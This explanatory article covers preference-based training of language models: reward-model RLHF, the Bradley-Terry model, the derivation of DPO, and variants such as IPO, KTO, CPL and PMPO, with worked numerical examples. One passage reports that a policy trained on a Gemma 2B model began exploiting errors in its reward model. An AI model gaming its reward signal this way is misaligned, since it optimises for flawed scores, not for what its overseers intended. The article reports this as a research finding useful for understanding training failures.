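# Learning policies from unlabelled or implicit preference data, compared with reward-model RLHF

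## Preference labels and what reward-model RLHF does with them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as being helpful or keeping the right tone. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with it, and Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, lists Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and NVIDIA's Nemotron as also trained with it. As of 2026, RLHF is one of several training stages. Developers usually train a language model on example answers first, then on preferences, and often add reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

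Standard RLHF needs many recorded human judgements and a separate model that predicts them. Both are expensive and prone to error, so researchers have looked for ways to learn with fewer judgements, lower-quality ones or none, and to drop the separate model.

A *prompt* is the text someone gives a language model, and a *response* is the text the model returns. A *policy* is the model under training, seen as a probability distribution that assigns each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$. A *preference label* is a recorded judgement that one response is better than another for the same prompt.

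*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt is "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" and the model responds "YES, water is wet." We can compare this with a second possible response, the single word "YES". A labeller who reads both and picks the single word has produced one preference label. The label records only that one answer was preferred to the other, so a labeller can produce one even when both answers are wrong.

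### From comparisons to a trained policy

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the method to modern neural networks, using Atari games and simulated robots. They wanted to train behaviour that a person can recognise but cannot demonstrate, such as a backflip by a robot with a very non-human body. Having a person score everything the robot did would have taken hundreds or thousands of hours. Instead, they showed contractors pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, asked which was better, and fitted a function to predict the answers. They then used that function to score the rest of the robot's behaviour. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and the experiments with human feedback needed between half an hour and five hours of a person's time.

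*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline that most later work on language models takes as its baseline. The team started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. This imitation model served as the *reference policy*, the starting point that later training should stay close to.

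For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeller then ranked between four and nine responses. Ranking is a quick way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. But the pairs overlap heavily, because each response appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to process all the pairs from each prompt together.

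The labels go into a *reward model*, a separate network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a language model by removing its last layer and training it to output a score. To connect scores with labels, they needed an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

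$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when $y_1$ scores one point higher, and 95% when $y_1$ scores three points higher. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

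Training then amounts to choosing the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. With $y_w$ for the response the labeller preferred and $y_l$ for the other, the reward model minimises the negative log-likelihood over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of labelled pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

If the reward model scores "YES" three points above "YES, water is wet.", the labelled pair from the example adds about 0.05 to the loss. If it scores "YES" three points below, the pair adds about 3.05. Pairs where the reward model strongly disagrees with the label therefore dominate the training signal, which is a problem when the label is wrong.

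The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a given prompt does not change any prediction (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). Scores of 2 and −1 fit the example exactly as well as scores of 102 and 99. A reward model's score therefore does not measure whether a response is good in absolute terms, and scores from different prompts cannot be compared.

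The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that each response has a single value and that preferences are transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C will tend to prefer A to C. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that real preferences can form a cycle when a different quality decides each comparison. They also cite a result that pairwise labels from a mixed group of annotators cannot identify the kinds of annotator in the group; doing so requires rankings of three or more responses. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* adds that preferences drift, even during labelling, and depend on how the question is framed. The model is still useful, but even a perfectly fitted reward model simplifies what labellers want.

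The last stage is reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The full objective subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

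KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the policy $\pi$ matches the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and grows as the policy favours responses the reference policy would rarely give. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty, so a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to where it started.

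The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate. It learned from particular responses, and its scores for very different text are extrapolations. Without a penalty, a policy can end up producing odd responses that get undeservedly high scores. Errors can grow at this stage even near the reference policy. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that when the reward counts for much more than the penalty, a small gap between two scores can move a great deal of probability from one response to the other.

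Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In their 2022 results, labellers preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. When the models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. According to *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), many recent pipelines use methods that compare a group of responses to the same prompt, which avoids training another network.

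The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts without human labels, and the reward model scored the policy's responses in place of a labeller. So even standard RLHF does much of its learning on unlabelled prompts, and it uses human judgement only to fit the reward model beforehand.

### Where the preference comes from, and where it goes

Departures from this pipeline change one of two things, and it helps to keep them apart.

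One is the source of the preference. People may have stated it in labels, as above, though some labels may be wrong or there may be only a few. If nobody stated a ranking, someone may infer one from how the data arose or from what a user did; this is an *implicit preference*. Or there may be no preference information, only prompts and responses.

The other is how preferences are used to train the policy. They can train a reward model, which is then used to train the policy, or they can train the policy directly with one supervised loss, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO).

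Whether preference pairs are labelled and whether they are used to train a reward model are separate choices. Labelled pairs can train a reward model or train a policy directly, and so can unlabelled pairs. For example, a developer can pair a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one, treat the correct one as preferred, and use the pair for either purpose.

The water example can arrive in any of three forms:

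| Form of the data | What the record contains | What someone still has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled pair | The prompt, both responses, and a mark that "YES" is better | How the labeller would judge other responses |
| Implied preference | The prompt, the response "YES, water is wet.", and the user's next message, "I said YES or NO only" | That the message is a complaint, and what response would have satisfied the user |
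| Unlabelled data | The prompt and both responses | Which response is better |

The user's message is in some ways better evidence than the label because it comes from the person who wrote the prompt, whereas Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labellers had to guess what somebody else had wanted. But the user did not compare answers. The single-word answer does not appear in that conversation, so a method that learns from the conversation has to infer the alternative from the complaint. Many follow-up messages are not complaints, and a user who moves on to another topic may have been satisfied or may have given up.

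Unlabelled data doesn't contain even a complaint to interpret. A person can see that the shorter answer follows the instruction, but nothing in the file records that. Any method that ranks the two responses therefore needs information from outside the data, such as an assumption about how good and bad responses differ or what a pretrained model already represents about instructions. Whether the ranking is right depends on the accuracy of that information.

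The vocabulary of the field invites a confusion here. An *implicit reward* has nothing to do with an implicit preference. It is a score that one can compute from any trained policy by comparing it with its reference policy:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose the reference policy gives the answer "YES" a probability of 10% and the trained policy gives it 40%. The logarithm of the ratio is about 1.39, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit reward is about 0.14. This calculation uses only the two policies' probabilities, regardless of the data used to train them. DPO uses the implicit reward in place of a reward model's score, but the preferences it trains on are usually explicit labels from people or another model. Conversely, one can train an explicit reward model on preferences inferred from user behaviour.

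A method without a reward model can still need preference labels. The DPO loss uses the same records as the reward-model loss above, each a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. Raheja and Pochhi distinguish two approximations in standard RLHF: it converts pairwise choices into a single score per response, and it relies on a reward model fitted to limited data to score text that model has not seen. DPO avoids the second by removing the reward model, but it keeps the first, the Bradley–Terry step. A policy fitted once to a fixed set of pairs also misses the extra training that a reward model makes possible by scoring new responses to unlabelled prompts, as it did for the 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT.

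### Why labels are costly and when they fail

In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about half a million dollars, with weekly batches delivered over perhaps six weeks. Teams expect to throw away much of the early data. Labels work best when they compare responses from the model in training or a closely related one, so teams need new labels as the model improves. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

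Paid preference labels are only moderately consistent. Ouyang and colleagues screened and instructed their labellers, but pairs of labellers still agreed on only 73% of comparisons, against about 50% expected by chance. Their reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 70%. These figures are close to the labellers' agreement with each other, so a reward model could hardly have done much better on this measure.

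More recent figures are similar. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers and reached an agreement score of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, after the researchers excluded a sixth person who agreed less with the rest. In 63% of the conflicting judgements, one person called a pair equal and another picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well. This suggests that much of what looks like noise comes from close calls. A dataset that records only a winner and a loser turns a close call into a firm preference. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by recording a tie as half a vote for each side.

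Other errors are plain mistakes. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found many wrong labels in benchmarks of answers to questions about images. The researchers had to correct them by hand before using the data.

All these figures concern answers that people can more or less assess. Learning from comparisons assumes that people can recognise good work even if they could not produce it. That assumption can fail for a long proof or a large change to unfamiliar software. The labeller still picks one of the two answers, based on whatever they could see, and the resulting record looks like any other. Lambert lists the usual biases, which are towards longer answers, certain kinds of formatting, and answers that flatter labellers or agree with their views. The bias towards length is fairly easy to detect and correct for, but the bias towards flattery is harder because it reflects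 something in the labellers that written instructions rarely cover.

Collecting more labels averages out random mistakes but not mistakes that most labellers share. If most people find the same wrong proof convincing, they will agree with one another and the dataset will look clean. High agreement is therefore evidence of a good label only where people can judge the work. When they can't, a reward model fitted to their choices learns to predict what convinces them.

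## Fitting a policy directly to preferences

Reward-model RLHF uses preference labels to train a reward model, then uses reinforcement learning to train a policy on the model's scores. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that the second step has an exact analytical solution that makes the reward model unnecessary, and they derived their method, DPO, from it.

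### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the objective of the last RLHF stage, which is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. For a single prompt $x$, dividing by $-\beta$ and moving the reward inside the logarithm turns it into an equivalent minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

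The denominator is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, so that better responses gain weight. If these products added up to one, they would form a probability distribution, and the expression would be the KL divergence between $\pi$ and that distribution. In general they don't, so we divide them by their sum, called the partition function:

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

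$Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, so dividing by it only shifts the objective by a constant. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore the reweighted reference policy itself:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This formula was known before DPO. It is hard to use directly, because computing $Z(x)$ for a language model means summing over every possible response. The new step was to read it backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

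$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward. The second is unknown, but it is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the unknown term cancels:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

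What remains is to choose the policy that makes the recorded labels most probable, just as one would choose a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is the reward-model loss with the score replaced by the implicit reward $\hat r$ of the policy being trained. Computing it requires the probabilities of two recorded responses under two models, so training doesn't need to generate new text.

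### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and $\beta = 1$.

| Response | Reward | $e^{r}$ | Probability under the best policy | Log-ratio to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | −0.309 |
| B | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0.691 |
| C | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | −1.309 |

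The exponentials add up to 11.107, and dividing each by that total gives the probabilities. Each log-ratio in the last column is lower than the corresponding reward by 1.309, which is $\log Z(x)$. Because this offset is the same for every response, the log-ratios differ by the same amounts as the rewards, so B is still one point above A, and A is one point above C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labellers would prefer B to A 73% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, and the log-ratios alone are enough to calculate both figures.

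For the same rewards, the policy moves further when $\beta$ is smaller. With $\beta = 0.1$, B gets more than 99.9% of the probability. With $\beta = 10$, the three responses get 33%, 37% and 30%, close to their starting probabilities.

### What the gradient does

Training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ step by step against the gradient of the loss:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

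Each step makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. The factor in front is a weight between 0 and 1 that is larger the worse the policy ranks the pair. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and every weight is 0.5. The weight falls to about 0.05 when the preferred response's implicit reward is three points higher than the rejected one's, and rises to about 0.95 when it is three points lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the language model could degenerate.

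In the three-response example, about 73 of every 100 labels on A and B favour B, and 27 favour A. At the best policy, each of the 73 has a weight of 0.27 and each of the 27 has a weight of 0.73, so their gradients cancel and the policy stops changing. The minority labels keep the policy from widening the gap between A and B too far.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. In *Lecture 6* of the RLHF Book's course, Lambert warns that the gap can therefore widen while the preferred response becomes less probable. Suppose the policy in the example moved to 25% for A, 5% for B and 70% for C. For a label that prefers A to B, the loss would fall from 0.69 to 0.18, even though A has become less probable and C, which the label does not mention, now has most of the probability.

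### What the derivation assumes

DPO recovers the best policy under three assumptions. Labellers must choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. The policy must be able to represent any distribution over responses for every prompt. The dataset must contain enough labels on every comparison to determine how often people prefer each response to the other. The proof also needs a reference policy that gives every response some probability, since no reward can raise a probability of zero.

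The first assumption matters less for the comparison with reward-model RLHF than one might expect. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proved in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and reward-model RLHF have the same best policy even when people do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, as long as some finite reward fits the preferences best. If the model is wrong about people, both methods then reach the same wrong policy. The second assumption matters more, because real networks share parameters across prompts, and a network that cannot represent the best policy may learn a different policy under each method.

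### Early results and adoption

The 2023 experiments used models with up to 6 billion parameters. In one test, the models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference policy, even when PPO trained on the true reward. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 chose DPO's output over human-written summaries 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People who compared the two methods' summaries directly chose DPO's 58% of the time.

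The same summarisation models did fairly well on news articles, which they had not been trained on. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 36% of the time, and PPO's 26% of the time. DPO did better here even though only PPO had used extra unlabelled prompts. The test was small, and Rafailov and colleagues left open how the two methods generalise more broadly.

According to Lambert, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF when DPO appeared in May 2023. It took them until the autumn to find data and settings that worked, and then open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 made DPO popular. Developers now train models in many rounds, and DPO is one of several interchangeable methods they can use for a round. Its main limitation in that role is that the dataset and $\beta$ fix in advance how far the policy moves, whereas reinforcement learning keeps sampling new responses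 and can adjust during training.

### When every label agrees

Minority labels can balance majority labels only if the dataset contains some. Most datasets have one label per pair, so each recorded preference looks unanimous. Even with three independent labels, if people prefer one response to another 80% of the time, all three will favour it about half the time, and the dataset will then show no disagreement about that pair.

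Azar and colleagues showed that DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference policy has no effect when one response is always preferred to another. The Bradley–Terry model can predict a preference of 100% only if the difference in rewards is infinite, so the best policy gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. Near-certain preferences cause a milder form of the problem. In the Bradley–Terry model, moving a preference from 99% to 99.6% takes about as large a change in reward as moving it from 50% to 73%.

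Reward-model RLHF starts from the same formula but usually avoids the worst of this, somewhat by accident. Developers regularise the reward model and stop its training early, and the resulting underfitting keeps its scores finite, so the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), leaves out the Bradley–Terry step. It maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's response to another sampled response, minus the usual KL penalty. Since a probability cannot exceed one, the reward for winning is bounded. The loss on labelled pairs is a squared error:

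$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

Each label pulls the gap between the log-ratios towards $1/(2\beta)$ and no further. If labels on the same pair disagree, the gap settles at the average of their targets. IPO needs the same labelled pairs as DPO, but it can work with only one label per pair. The difference between IPO and DPO is clearest with two responses and a reference policy that gives each a probability of 50%. The table shows the probability that the best policy assigns to the more popular response.

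| Labels favouring it | DPO, $\beta=1$ | DPO, $\beta=10$ | IPO, $\beta=1$ | IPO, $\beta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 53% | 57% | 51% |
| 99% | 99% | 61% | 62% | 51% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 51% |

Going from 99% to 100% agreement overrides even a strong penalty under DPO but changes almost nothing under IPO. The drawback is that IPO distinguishes less between a clear preference and a unanimous one. The same $\beta$ also gives a different penalty strength in each method, so a value that works for one may not suit the other.

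In a small experiment with three responses and one label on each pair, DPO put all its probability on the response that won both of its comparisons, at every penalty strength tested. IPO stayed near the reference when the penalty was strong. If a response never wins, DPO also drives its probability to zero. This matters more in practice because most responses in a language dataset appear only once. These 2024 experiments used at most four possible responses and did not test language models. Short training also limits how far DPO can go, so not every trained model reaches the infinite gap that the loss favors.

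### Sequences of actions

A language model's response can be treated as a single choice, but a robot makes a long series of choices, and a labeller who compares two video clips judges them all at once. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare the total reward in each clip. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) gives a case in which that assumption fails. If a robot earns a reward only on reaching a goal, two clips that end before the goal both have a total reward of zero, but a person would prefer a clip in which the robot moves towards the goal to one in which it moves away.

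They assume instead that people judge by *regret*, meaning how much worse the robot's actions were than those of the best policy. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) had found that regret described a set of human preferences better than total reward did and led to policies better aligned with what people wanted.

The assumption also solves a mathematical problem. In DPO the unknown constant cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. Two clips pass through different situations, or states, so their constants would not cancel. Regret depends on the *advantage* of an action, which is its long-run value minus the value of the state it was taken in, so the constant is already gone. In a standard version of reinforcement learning that also rewards some randomness, the advantage of action $a$ in state $s$ under the best policy is simply $\beta\log\pi^*(a\mid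 s)$. The loss therefore needs only the policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPL}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\sum_{t\in\text{preferred}}\gamma^t\beta\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t) - \sum_{t\in\text{rejected}}\gamma^t\beta\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\right)\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight. Apart from its reference policy, DPO is the special case in which each clip has one action and both clips start from the same state. With unlimited preferences that follow regret, minimizing the loss recovers the best policy. With a limited dataset, many policies fit equally well, and some of them favour actions that nobody has labelled. Hejna and colleagues broke these ties by giving the rejected clip a lower weight, which favours policies that stay near the recorded actions.

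The tests covered six simulated robot tasks, such as opening a drawer, and used recordings from policies that succeeded about half the time. With one comparison for every two clips and access to the robot's exact state, the direct method beat the main alternative, which learned a reward first, on five of the six tasks. With the same number of comparisons but only camera images, the two performed about equally, but the direct method trained 1.6 times as fast and used 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million. However, the labels in these tests came from an expert policy and were designed to follow regret.

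Results with human labels were mixed. On four simulated walking and hopping datasets with 100 or 500 human preferences each, the direct method did much better than its rivals on one and much worse on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the poor result was due to the labels, which came from one person following rules planned in advance. They also had to train a model to predict preferences between whole clips and use it to create more labels, so this version still needed a separate model. The method also requires the labeller's discount factor, which is difficult to find out.

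Other work on control has taken similar approaches. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* scores a whole policy by how well it agrees with the labels. On tasks with human labels, it matched or beat methods that learn a reward first. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on the regret-based loss to learn safe behaviour from recorded data.

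### Single responses marked good or bad

Users of a chatbot rarely compare two answers, but they may press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. These records are easy to collect in large numbers, but DPO cannot use them directly because it needs two responses to the same prompt to cancel the constant. In the three-response example, suppose someone gives A its true reward of 1. The policy's log-ratio for A is −0.309. The remaining 1.309 is the constant, which depends on the rewards of B and C, and the record does not contain those.

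One way round this is to estimate the constant. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (Faye, Azzag and Lebbah, 2025) describes an earlier method, direct reward optimisation, that trains a second network to predict it, and proposes computing it from several scored responses to the same prompt instead. In the paper's tests, this beat both direct reward optimisation and KTO, described below. But the calculation sums over only the responses in the dataset, so the resulting targets leave no probability for anything else the model could write. That is a strong assumption when each prompt has only a few recorded responses.

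Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, replaced the constant with a common point of comparison. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Let $\rho$ be the log-ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's. Each response contributes

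$$\ell(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(\rho - z_0))\big] & \text{if the response is good}\\[4pt] \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-\rho))\big] & \text{if the response is bad}\end{cases}$$

$z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. A good response lowers the loss only if its log-ratio rises above that average, so the policy gains nothing from a general drift away from the reference. Estimating $z_0$ exactly would require generating new text. The method instead approximates it by pairing each prompt with a response to a different prompt in the same batch, which is biased but takes little compute. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ can compensate when one kind of mark is rarer than the other.

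KTO also gives outliers less weight than DPO does. Under DPO, a pair that the policy ranks very wrongly gets almost full weight. Under KTO, a response's weight is highest at the reference point and falls towards zero on both sides, so a response that is labelled good but that the policy rates far below average has little effect. This helps if the label is wrong, but it makes KTO underfit if the response is good and hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore expect DPO to work better on clean, consistent pairs and KTO on noisy ones. Lambert's lecture also covers conservative DPO, which keeps the pairs but allows for wrong labels.

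In experiments published in 2024, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. The largest gain was on school mathematics problems, where a model trained with KTO got 53.5% right and one trained with DPO got 40.0%. The researchers made most of the training data by splitting ordinary preference pairs, marking every winner as good and every loser as bad. This conversion is crude because both answers in a pair can be wrong.

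Two checks tested whether KTO was still benefiting from the pairs. The first discarded up to 90% of the good responses, which left most of the bad ones without a partner, and KTO still did better than DPO trained on the full data. The second kept only one response per prompt from another dataset, which cut the training data by 72%. KTO again had a higher win rate than DPO, 63% against 60%, although the margins of error overlap. So pairs are not essential, at least when both good and bad labels are available. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) has since adapted the method to language models that produce text by gradually refining it, and *SLIME* (2026) still presents KTO as a way to learn from very unbalanced data.

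### Only good or only bad examples

Sometimes a dataset has just one kind of mark, for instance when every attempt at a hard problem has failed. If all the examples are good, the policy can simply imitate them. Bad examples are harder to use, because they show what to avoid but not what to do instead. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, proposed a method called PMPO that handles either case. With accepted responses $\mathcal{D}_a$ and rejected responses $\mathcal{D}_r$, it maximises

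$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}_a}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}_r}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big)$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ uses only the accepted responses, and setting $\alpha = 0$ uses only the rejected ones. The divergence runs in the opposite direction from the RLHF penalty, so it rises steeply when the policy gives very low probability to responses that the reference policy produces.

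The three-response example shows why this matters when every mark is negative. Each response starts with a probability of one third, and only C is marked as bad. With $\beta = 6$, the best policy gives A and B 40% each and C 20%. With $\beta = 3$, it removes C completely and splits its share between A and B. Below 3 there is no best policy, because pushing C toward zero improves the objective without limit, and nothing controls what happens to A and B. This is consistent with the experiments on simulated control tasks, where learning from rejections alone worked with a strong penalty and could quickly collapse without one.

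Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested a robot stacking task in which each situation had one recorded action, marked as accepted or rejected. Imitating all the recorded actions earned an average reward of 24, and giving accepted actions extra weight raised it only to 26. Combining imitation with learning from rejected actions earned 77, and using all three earned 93. They built the dataset to contain many bad episodes and few good ones, so these results are closer to a best case for negative feedback than to a typical one.

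They also trained Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, and got results competitive with DPO. A reward model fitted to human preferences decided which responses counted as good, so this experiment avoided reinforcement learning but still used a reward model. Midway through, the policy trained on both good and bad marks began to exploit errors in the reward model and got worse by an independent measure, which shows that a direct loss does not protect a policy from a flawed source of marks.

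### The signal that remains

These methods reduce what a record has to contain from a comparison to a single mark, but they all rely on labels to show which response is better or whether a response is good or bad. If every label were replaced with a coin flip, DPO and IPO would have their lowest loss when all log-ratios are equal, so the best policy would be the reference policy. In KTO with equal weights, the good and bad marks on each response would cancel, so the loss would be constant and the policy would learn nothing. In PMPO with $\alpha = 0.5$, only the penalty would be left.

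Flipping every label would be worse, because the same losses would then train the policy towards the responses people like least. Even data made up entirely of failures is informative only because a person or program identified them as failures.

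## When direct fitting and reward modelling give different policies

The equivalence of DPO and reward-model RLHF assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses, but no real language model can. A model is *misspecified* when no setting of its parameters can represent the true reward or the best policy. In that case, DPO and RLHF can produce different policies even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

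### How DPO can lower the expected reward

Every policy has an implicit reward for each response, so the policies that a network can represent define a set $\mathcal{R}$ of implicit rewards that it can represent. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, proved that DPO picks the member of this set that best predicts the labels:

$$\hat r_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \arg\min_{\hat r\in\mathcal{R}}\; \sum_{x,\,y_1,\,y_2} n_{x,y_1,y_2}\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(P^*(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)\,\Big\|\,P_{\hat r}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)\Big)$$

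Here $P^*$ is the true probability that people prefer $y_1$, $P_{\hat r}$ is the probability predicted by the implicit reward, and $n$ is the number of times labellers compared the pair. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. If it doesn't, some predictions must be wrong, and DPO penalises errors less on pairs that labellers rarely compared.

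The three responses from the previous section show how much damage this can do. A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, the reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and $\beta = 1$. Suppose the policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. At $\theta = 0$ it matches the reference policy. Raising $\theta$ makes A more likely and B less likely, and lowering it does the opposite.

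Under this policy, A's implicit reward is $\theta$ points higher than C's. The true difference is one point, so if nearly all the labels compare A with C, DPO sets $\theta$ to 1. It then predicts those labels perfectly, but the probability of B, the best response, falls from 33% to 9%. The expected reward is $0.665\times 1 + 0.090\times 2 = 0.845$, lower than the untrained policy's 1.0.

RLHF with a correct reward model does not have this problem. The reinforcement learning stage maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty, which gives a $\theta$ of about −1. The table compares this value with DPO's result for different mixes of labels.

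| Method and labels | $\theta$ | A | B | C | Expected reward | After KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly A against C | 1.00 | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DPO, mostly A against B | −0.50 | 18.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| DPO, mostly B against C | −2.00 | 1.6% | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| DPO, all pairs equally | −0.43 | 20.5% | 48.1% | 31.4% | 1.17 | 1.11 |
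| RLHF, correct reward model | −1.00 | 9.1% | 66.4% | 24.5% | 1.42 | 1.15 |

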